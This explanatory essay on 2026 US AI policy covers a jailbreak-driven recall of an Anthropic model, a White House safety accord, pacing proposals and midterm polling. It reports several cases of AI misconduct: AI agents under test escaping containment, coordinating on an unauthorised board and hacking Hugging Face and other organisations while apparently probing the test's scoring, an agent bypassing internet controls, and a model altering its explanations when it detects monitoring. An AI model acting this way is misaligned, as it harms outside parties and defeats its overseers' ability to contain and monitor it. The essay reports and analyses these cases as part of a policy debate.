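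Anthropic did change the product. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that looks for dangerous requests, and said it blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the change made the product less useful to customers and added very little safety.

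The government got much more than a repair to one model. The company also promised to give it earlier access to the company's most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and computing power for research, though the company was already doing some of this work.

### OpenAI agrees to wait

While Fable was offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to release the models to a small group of partners first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch.

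OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave about 20 companies access. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the company had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which makes the government's role sound smaller than it was. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer".

OpenAI's own rules allowed it to release the model more widely. The company said Sol, the most capable of the three, had not crossed its "critical" threshold for cyber risk. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. The restriction also covered Terra, which OpenAI described as competitive with GPT-5.5, a model already available to the public.

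OpenAI warned that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, people who defend computer systems, and partners abroad. It said it had agreed to the process because this was the best way to reach a wider release within weeks. Anthropic's models were still offline, so OpenAI had good reason to think so.

### The case for acting fast

The best argument for the order is speed. Anthropic said that Fable had reached hundreds of millions of people, and a serious hole in its safeguards could have led to a lot of damage while officials drafted a rule or Congress held hearings. The government could also reverse the order if it turned out to be a mistake, and Fable came back after less than three weeks, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid.

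The order was poorly suited to this danger, though, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, whom the order did not mention. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, it could have obeyed the order and still left the jailbreak available to U.S. nationals in the country. The order protected the public from domestic attackers only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users this way.

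The order also took Mythos away from vetted organisations that were using it for defence, although Amazon's report concerned Fable's safeguards. And it barred Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to repair the model. The second letter restored their access to Mythos after two weeks.

A standard would have helped. Anthropic objected that if any narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because nobody knows how to make one that is completely resistant. The government never said that this was its standard, but it did not offer another one. Anthropic later proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points:

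- how much they add to what attackers can already do
- how many kinds of attack they help with
- how easily someone can turn them into an attack
- how easily someone can find them

These are sensible things to measure. But Anthropic is drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and developers who write the test for their own products may make it too easy to pass. A public body could use the same four points and set the passing mark itself.

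The decision also faced few checks. Kessler said that an "is informed" letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. In the 26 June letter, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

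### Was Anthropic singled out?

There were reasons to suspect favouritism. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order, saying it proved he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar cyber abilities.

The request to OpenAI weakens that suspicion, because it shows that officials were also worried about a company they got on with. But OpenAI received a request before its launch and kept its existing products on sale, while Anthropic received an order that took away a product people were already using. If Sacks's account is right, this difference could simply reflect Anthropic's refusal to act voluntarily. Publishing the evidence would have helped to settle this, and the government had the most to gain from doing so if its case was strong.

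Anthropic objected to the way the government used this power, but said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power in an essay days before the letter arrived, and asked for protection against political favouritism.

### What it meant for customers and allies

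The order made no exception for friendly countries. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but the order shut out its foreign staff too. Axios reported that the loss of the models had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world.

Bracy notes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that the timing was also awkward, because the G7 countries were meeting as the effects spread. American organisations got Mythos back first. By 30 June the department had lifted the formal controls on both models, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for its other partners at home and abroad.

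The order gave business customers another reason to avoid depending on a single supplier. "You can't rely on something that could be switched off," one person told Axios for *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). Martin Chorzempa, a researcher at the Peterson Institute, expected users to conclude that the government could cut off future models from OpenAI and Google too.

William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, considers this problem in *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Too little control lets dangerous technology reach hostile countries, but too much sends foreign buyers elsewhere and American companies lose the revenue that pays for their next products. He says this happened with night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption,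 among others.

Reinsch thinks both camps in Washington are wrong. Those who favour strict controls assume American technology will always be the best, while those who want to sell it everywhere ignore that some will probably reach China and Russia. He also doubts that technical fixes can settle the matter, since none is permanent. He predicted that Anthropic would probably satisfy the government with better defences and more testing, which is roughly what happened.

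He concludes that the United States should "run faster" than its rivals. That might keep it ahead of China, but it does not address the worry behind the Fable order. Running faster would produce more capable models sooner, and a criminal who gets around an American model's safeguards benefits if that model is the best in the world.

His point about foreign buyers is more persuasive. A hospital in Canada or a bank in Japan might accept a somewhat worse model if no American official could withdraw it overnight. Several weeks of disruption alone probably won't make many customers switch, but repeated orders could.

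### A voluntary system with a threat behind it

The executive order of 2 June had offered developers a different route, the voluntary 30-day review. Those who took part could also help the government choose trusted partners for early access. The order set an August deadline for a formal process to assess models' cyber abilities.

Kessler's testimony in July made this invitation harder for companies to refuse. Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's route. He also said he expected the government to develop more rules on releases, though he told another member he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

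By December 2026 the White House's review was still officially voluntary, and Congress had not created a licensing system. But some AI executives reportedly thought the government expected early access, and in October Michael was still defending export controls as a way to keep companies in line.

This is a weak, informal form of pre-release approval. A developer can legally release a model without asking, but it now has reason to fear that the government will withdraw the model afterwards. The arrangement's flexibility is useful when the technology changes every few months. It also favours large developers with staff in Washington, who can find out what officials want before a launch. A smaller company would have to guess, because there are no published requirements for a model to meet.

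## The July 2026 AI attacks and the White House accord

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents, but a large group of them got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for people to download.

About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and they exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

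Hugging Face noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. Over the next two months, three more developers reported that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Most of the details below come from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* adds Anthropic's fourth case.

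| Developer | Date of disclosure (2026) | What its models did | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Broke into three organisations, with a fourth case reported later | Staff reviewed 141,000 test runs |
| Meta | 5 August | Broke into another company | Meta blamed a faulty setup during testing by an outside firm, Irregular |
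| Google | 18 September | Broke into three companies in May | The Wall Street Journal had made an inquiry |

OpenAI's agents may also have breached government systems. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* says they compromised systems belonging to Australia and Canada. The research lab Transluce said the tactics used in attempts to hack a Canadian government website resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but it did not confidently attribute the attempts to them.

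### Why the attacks changed the debate

When the Commerce Department took Anthropic's Fable offline in June, officials were worried about people misusing a model. In July, AI models attacked outsiders without anyone asking them to, during tests meant to measure how dangerous the models were.

This exposed a gap in pre-release approval. A rule about releasing models, such as the voluntary review that Trump had ordered in June, can't prevent harm that happens while a developer is still testing them. To prevent another incident like the one involving Hugging Face, somebody would have to check what the developer does internally.

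The attacks also made it harder to trust developers to report their own accidents. Hugging Face found the first one, and Google kept quiet about its own for four months, until a newspaper asked about it.

It is fair to read Meta's case as an ordinary engineering mistake that calls for better test environments. That explanation is less convincing for OpenAI, whose agents got around the restrictions on them and then cooperated in an attack. And if four of the world's richest technology companies all failed to contain their models within a few months, containment is probably harder than it sounds.

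### The companies pause, and Trump refuses

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, after an agent bypassed its internet controls, the company stopped most work that let its most capable models use software tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour.

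These pauses came late. The day after OpenAI halted the rollout, the New York Times reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders. The story broke during a speech by OpenAI's Sam Altman at an event where the company was launching more independent AI products (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

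Meanwhile, some people in the industry were calling for "pacing", which means slowing AI development or making its speed depend on safety conditions. AI company employees used the word in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

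Amodei asked for independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination between developers and cooperation between countries. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

President Trump rejected new guardrails within days. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). His administration mainly argued that regulation could make the United States lose its lead over China.

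### What the accord says

On 29 September Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The text, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", fits on one page, with a second page for the signatures.

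The accord first makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models then promises "four layers of controls and audits", which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes almost in full.

| Layer | What the company promises | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | The company's staff |
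| Internal review | Make sure the controls work and fix any problems | A separate team of the company's staff |
| External review | Have an outsider assess whether the controls work | An independent auditor or evaluator that the company works with |
| Board oversight | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure problems get fixed | An independent committee of the company's directors |

"Alignment" here means whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The first layer directly covers the July attacks, because companies promise that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

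The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but gave no date or conditions for doing so.

The whole agreement is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Each company's test results go to its own board, and the government has no role in checking them.

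The external auditor is the most valuable part of the accord, because without one a company would be the only judge of its own safety. But a company that can choose its auditor can avoid a strict one. Financial auditing has the same problem, but there the law sets the standards, and auditors can be punished for ignoring them. The AI auditors, by contrast, will apply standards that the companies they audit are still writing.

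Even a strict auditor may struggle to judge how a model behaves. Auditors can learn a lot from a model's written reasoning, but OpenAI found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. According to Tom's Hardware, the model began to recognise when researchers were watching and changed its explanations. Bad outcomes in one OpenAI safety test fell from 18.8 percent with the older model to 3.4 percent with Astra, so Astra seemed to behave much better, but the difficulty of monitoring its reasoning made that harder to confirm.

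Seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made a similar promise to the Biden White House in 2023. They agreed to allow security testing "carried out in part by independent experts", as O'Brien and Miller reported. They also promised to report their technology's flaws and risks publicly. The 2026 accord is more detailed about who is responsible inside a company, but its four layers do not include public reporting. This omission is strange because the public learned of one attack that summer only because a newspaper asked.

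Companies can also change their voluntary promises. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the safeguards for its fourth level of danger before its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under its third-level protections without having fully defined them, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in 2024 and had defined the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level. Nobody outside the company could have stopped the revision, though it may have been sensible.

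The accord has some value. A public promise signed by a chief executive gives journalists, employees and shareholders something to hold the company to, and rivals that distrust each other agreed on the same outline. Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

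### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force. The name comes from his decision to rebrand AI as "super intelligence", a term he ordered federal agencies to use in official communications wherever the law allows. Researchers usually reserve the term for AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, and no such AI exists yet.

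Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. He is a lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, in Trump's first term. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

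The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). It is also expected to examine how companies report AI hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better with the powers it already has. If it does this well, it could fill the accord's gap on public reporting.

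None of the four named leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which tests AI models and runs the export controls that took Fable offline. Clayton seems to prioritize speed. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, he told the Wall Street Journal, "The risk of not being first is high."

By December the task force had taken its first "action", over the Anthropic model that submitted visa applications during a test. Its report was due around the start of February 2027. The task force has no statutory authority, so it can recommend rules for developers but can't impose them.

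### Anthropic asks for a law

On 30 November Amodei announced in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic did it "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

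Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at spotting misuse. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the delay let the company move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

Amodei's larger worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build the next generation of models. He said AI could not yet do this without people but might soon. Anthropic had let METR examine its internal data, and METR had just estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Anthropic would be moving much faster than in 2025 even with a six-week delay.

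His proposals for Congress would go well beyond the accord. They include:

- risk assessments for commercial AI models
- "rigorous, mandatory testing by government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license"
- outside evaluators inside each company, with access similar to an employee's
- a power to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety
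- a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, before a developer uses a new frontier model to help build the next one

The testing and blocking powers would create real pre-release approval, and the blocking power would also extend to training. That would address the gap the July attacks exposed. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents his proposals as a minimum and opposes any broad federal ban on state AI laws.

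Altman also called for limits on superintelligence. The heads of the two best-known American developers were now asking for more restrictions than the president was willing to impose.

### How much time would a waiting period buy?

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day version, which exempts safety work, and calls it an experiment.

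The rule would slow research less than its length suggests, because researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in a simulation of how AI might speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, compared with the year or two Amodei had hoped for.

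These numbers depend on assumptions about a process that nobody has observed. They also leave out another purpose of the wait, which is to let people study a new model before it helps design its successor. Even a short delay could be useful if people found a serious flaw during it. But the proposal still looks like a weak way to gain time.

Critics who fear superintelligence want far more. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85.

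In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. American developers are rarely more than a year ahead of Chinese ones, so a slowdown that long would probably need an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate one.

Amodei thinks a complete pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

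### Are the companies trying to shut out competitors?

Some critics think these proposals go too far and would mainly benefit the companies making them. This is the charge of regulatory capture.

Licensing could help large developers in two ways. First, a developer has to pay for tests, auditors and lawyers no matter how few customers it has, and OpenAI can afford this far more easily than a new company can.

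The second concerns open-weight models. Their developers can't recall them, and other people can remove the training that makes them refuse dangerous requests. A law that required every developer to keep control of its safeguards would therefore effectively ban the most capable open-weight models, even if it never mentioned them. Companies that sell access to closed models would lose some of their cheapest competitors.

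The best evidence for the charge is commercial. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that by September, open-weight models were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American models. Many of the open models are Chinese, and they cost customers less to run. In July, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models.

Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that this was "very suspicious timing" for companies to ask for a slowdown, though she believes their safety worries are also genuine. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

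In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that regulating developers with large legal teams would let them write the rules and keep new competitors out. He also says that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but never addresses how to control the officials who could switch it off.

His point about officials is a good one, especially since the government never published its evidence for the Fable order. His argument about competition is weaker. A rule that covers only frontier models would not apply to a video start-up, although it could leave the start-up without a cheap open-weight model to build on. Companies trying to join the leading group would have the most to lose directly.

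### Does a costly delay prove sincerity?

Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company merely pretending to be worried would not give up anything valuable. Amodei says Anthropic lost much of its lead of several months by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company also angered the White House in 2025 by lobbying against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. That lobbying is hard to explain if Anthropic only wanted favourable treatment from regulators.

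The Google case also counts against the idea that companies exaggerate the danger to attract regulation, because a company that wanted to frighten Congress would have publicised its accidents.

The six-week delay is weaker evidence. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and can't check when training starts. Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. It also kept selling new products and released updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

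There is some independent reason to believe the delay was real. In an October document for prospective investors, Anthropic had already said it was delaying a new model by "more than a month", and a company that lies in such a document faces legal penalties. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something. It remains unclear how much the delay cost.

Sincere people can propose rules that shut out competitors, so it makes more sense to judge each proposal by what it would do than by its supporters' motives. Biotechnology companies came to like Cambridge's recombinant DNA ordinance, so industry support alone doesn't show that a rule is bad.

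One useful test of sacrifice is whether a proposal would hurt the company making it more than its rivals. A waiting period mostly passes, because the developer with the best new model would have to leave it out of its research while everyone else caught up. By contrast, restrictions on selling chips to China, which OpenAI reportedly supports, would hurt Chinese developers and do very little harm to OpenAI. Supporting them is therefore not evidence of sacrifice, though the restrictions may still be justified.

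It also matters who writes the safety test and who decides whether a model has passed. Amodei's proposal for testing by government agencies, or by organisations they license, is much better in this respect than the White House accord, which lets the companies set the standards together and choose their own auditors. The accord therefore looks more like a cartel than Amodei's proposed law does. Even under that law, the companies could gain a great deal of influence over an agency that depended on them for expertise.

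A fair law would restrict open-weight models according to measured danger and apply the same threshold to closed models. If legislators banned an open model but exempted an equally capable closed one, they would need evidence that the open one was significantly more dangerous because it could not be recalled after release. There is a reasonable argument that it is, but legislators should not assume so.

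### Pressure from shareholders

Selling shares to the public gives developers another reason not to slow down. An October essay in Common Dreams reports that Anthropic had committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable. The total averages about $1 billion a week. A pause in training wouldn't waste all of this, since the chips can also serve customers, but a long pause could make the bills hard to pay.

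The essay also warns that once pension funds own these shares, millions of households would have a financial interest in opposing any slowdown. The stock market regulator can delay an offering, but it can't block one on the grounds that the business is dangerous. The essay calls on Congress to require frontier developers to get a federal licence before offering shares. The licence would come with independent testing and a power to pause training that no computing contract could override.

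Anthropic went ahead with its share offering in November, even though its draft prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would postpone its own offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". That may reduce the pressure on OpenAI, but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also expect a return.

So far, investors have not obviously punished caution. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's second essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason, and six weeks is a short delay for investors to accept.

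Competitors may be a bigger problem. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying its next one. Customers who want the best model can switch in an afternoon, so a developer that slows down alone risks losing business. A legal waiting period would remove much of that risk within the United States, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to want one as well as a safety reason.

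## Data centres, state laws and the 2026 midterm elections

The White House accord of September 2026 left AI companies to police themselves. In polls that autumn, most Americans said they wanted the government to do more. On 3 November voters elected a new Congress and, in dozens of towns, voted directly on whether to allow data centres. These elections are a much better test of what effect public fear can have than the earlier fights over Claude and Fable, which officials started with little public involvement.

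### What Americans said they feared

In late September the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development in the United States. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent thought it was moving too quickly, 8 percent too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. Majorities of Republicans (54 percent) and Democrats (76 percent) said "too quickly".

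ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports on a poll of 2,545 adults by ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos. In the poll, 57 percent said AI was bad for society and 42 percent said it was good. Adults under 30 were the most negative, with 65 percent saying it was bad. Respondents split almost evenly on whether AI was good or bad for them personally.

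| Possible result of the growth of AI | Adults who saw a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humans go extinct | 33% |

Hacking probably ranked first because AI agents had spent the summer breaking into companies' systems. One adult in three saw a high risk of extinction, but the poll did not define "high", so someone might have called a 5 percent chance of extinction high and a 5 percent chance of losing their job low.

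Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, grouped the dangers differently in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked people to pick their top two concerns. Forty-four percent chose "safety and security", which combined scams and cyberattacks with dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity. The economy and society each got 35 percent. Because the "safety and security" category is so broad, a politician could cite the 44 percent as proof that voters fear AI will threaten humanity or that they are worried about scams.

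### How the wording changes the answer

A CNBC poll asked people to choose between letting companies keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations and pausing development, which is a harder question than whether AI is moving too fast. Nearly 55 percent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to continue, and 27 percent wanted a pause, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). These are Trump's most committed supporters, so their answers aren't directly comparable with those of AP-NORC's national sample. The wording also probably raised support for letting companies continue, because it implied that regulation was already coming. A September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

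Questions about regulation give steadier results. Navigator found that 66 percent wanted more regulation of AI and 12 percent wanted less. In Georgia, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) had the state university interview 1,000 likely voters by telephone between 7 and 15 October. Nearly seven in ten said the government should do more to regulate AI rather than leaving companies to regulate themselves. That wording favours the government, since few people would trust a company to judge itself. But 61 percent of Republicans in Georgia gave that answer, and Navigator found the same share of Republicans nationally with a more neutral question, so the result looks reliable.

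*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette. The survey defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Fifty-eight percent of respondents opposed companies building it, and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

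Pollsters asked all of these questions without telling people what they might lose under a restriction. AP-NORC found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to make human control of AI, workers' jobs and technological innovation high priorities. A legislator would have to trade these priorities against each other, and the polls provide little evidence of which one voters would give up.

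The polls also don't show clearly whom voters would trust to regulate AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Only 31 percent approved of how Trump was handling it. When Navigator let people name three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, 48 percent chose independent experts and 33 percent chose a new federal agency. AI companies got 21 percent, the same as an international organisation such as one under the United Nations.

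### How much did AI count in the vote?

AI quickly became a political priority. In December 2025, 7 percent of people in Navigator's polling put it among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on. The figure was 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. That put AI level with crime and taxes but well below the cost of living, which 61 percent named.

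AI looked much more important in exit polls on election day. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that 56 percent of voters in one poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But voters could give that answer for any number of issues. In the exit polls that CBS News (2026) published, about nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many named the cost of living. When voters had to pick one issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

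CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of voters opposed having a data centre nearby, both nationally and in every state with a close Senate race. Most of these opponents voted for Democrats, but most Republicans who objected still voted Republican.

A group of survey researchers think opposition to data centres helped Democrats win the midterms. In their August survey of 1,000 adults, those who opposed local data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48 percent to 25 percent. The link held after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics (*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, Talking Points Memo, 2026).

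The title claims more than the survey can show. The survey recorded people's intentions in August, and people often adopt the views of the party they already support. Long and Blaeser (2026), *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, shows signs of this, describing attitudes that became more negative and more polarised over six months. Republicans also had bigger problems than data centres, and Democrats would probably have done well even if none had been built. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, Trump's approval was 38 percent, and voters were angry about prices and the war with Iran.

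### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI policy, and both had money from AI executives. Leading the Future wanted light federal regulation, and its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Public First wanted stricter rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave it money, and the company gave millions of dollars to an associated non-profit on condition that none of it was spent on elections.

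NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the totals:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| What it wanted | Stricter oversight | Light federal rules |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided |

Leading the Future's success rate is less impressive than it looks, because the group gave money to many candidates in safe seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed election filings a week before the vote and found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

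The two networks fought mostly in the primaries, where the parties choose their candidates. They spent more than $21 million on the June primary for a Democratic seat in Manhattan. One candidate was Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law. Public First spent about twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him, but he lost.

The victory hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI staff protested, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

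The AI groups' largest general election bet also failed, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Two pro-industry committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. She lost in one of the country's safest Republican states. The money probably had little effect on the result. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the midterms and the crypto industry spent $166 million, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that this spending achieved little.

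Winning candidates did not always do what their sponsors wanted. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then backed the state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective thinks members of Congress will fear voters more than pro-AI money. That is plausible for an issue as visible as data centres. Voters pay much less attention to obscure clauses about audits, where lobbyists have more influence.

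### Ohio votes against data centres

Ohio had more local votes on data centres than any other state. On 3 November, 18 communities there voted on restrictions, bans or permits, and all 18 sided against the developers. The state already had 125 local moratoriums on data centres before election day (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*).

In Trenton, a small city in south-west Ohio, residents collected signatures for a ban on data centres of 25 megawatts or more. City officials had promised that the projects would fund a one-year break from one of the city's property taxes, a 30 percent discount at the YMCA and millions of dollars for schools. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce and Prologis, a property company building a 250-megawatt data centre there, gave money to a campaign against the ban. The ban passed with 80 percent of the vote, according to WVXU's *Trenton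 votes to ban data centers* (2026). It blocked a plan for a 1,000-megawatt Amazon site and left the future of the Prologis building unclear.

Voters in Piqua banned data centres and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved one for Meta. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* cites a count of 47 local measures nationwide, of which 44 had gone against data centres, one had gone in favour and two were undecided. Other outlets counted 41 or 43, but all found that restrictions won almost everywhere.

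People voted this way for ordinary reasons. Residents told WVXU that they were already struggling with their bills and feared what they would have to cut if electricity prices rose. They also mentioned noise, pollution, water and secretive officials (*WVXU's Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*, 2026). In the August survey, 28 percent of respondents gave environmental damage as a reason for opposition, 15 percent cited the quality of life nearby and 10 percent cited utility costs. Thirteen percent expressed distrust of AI or its industry.

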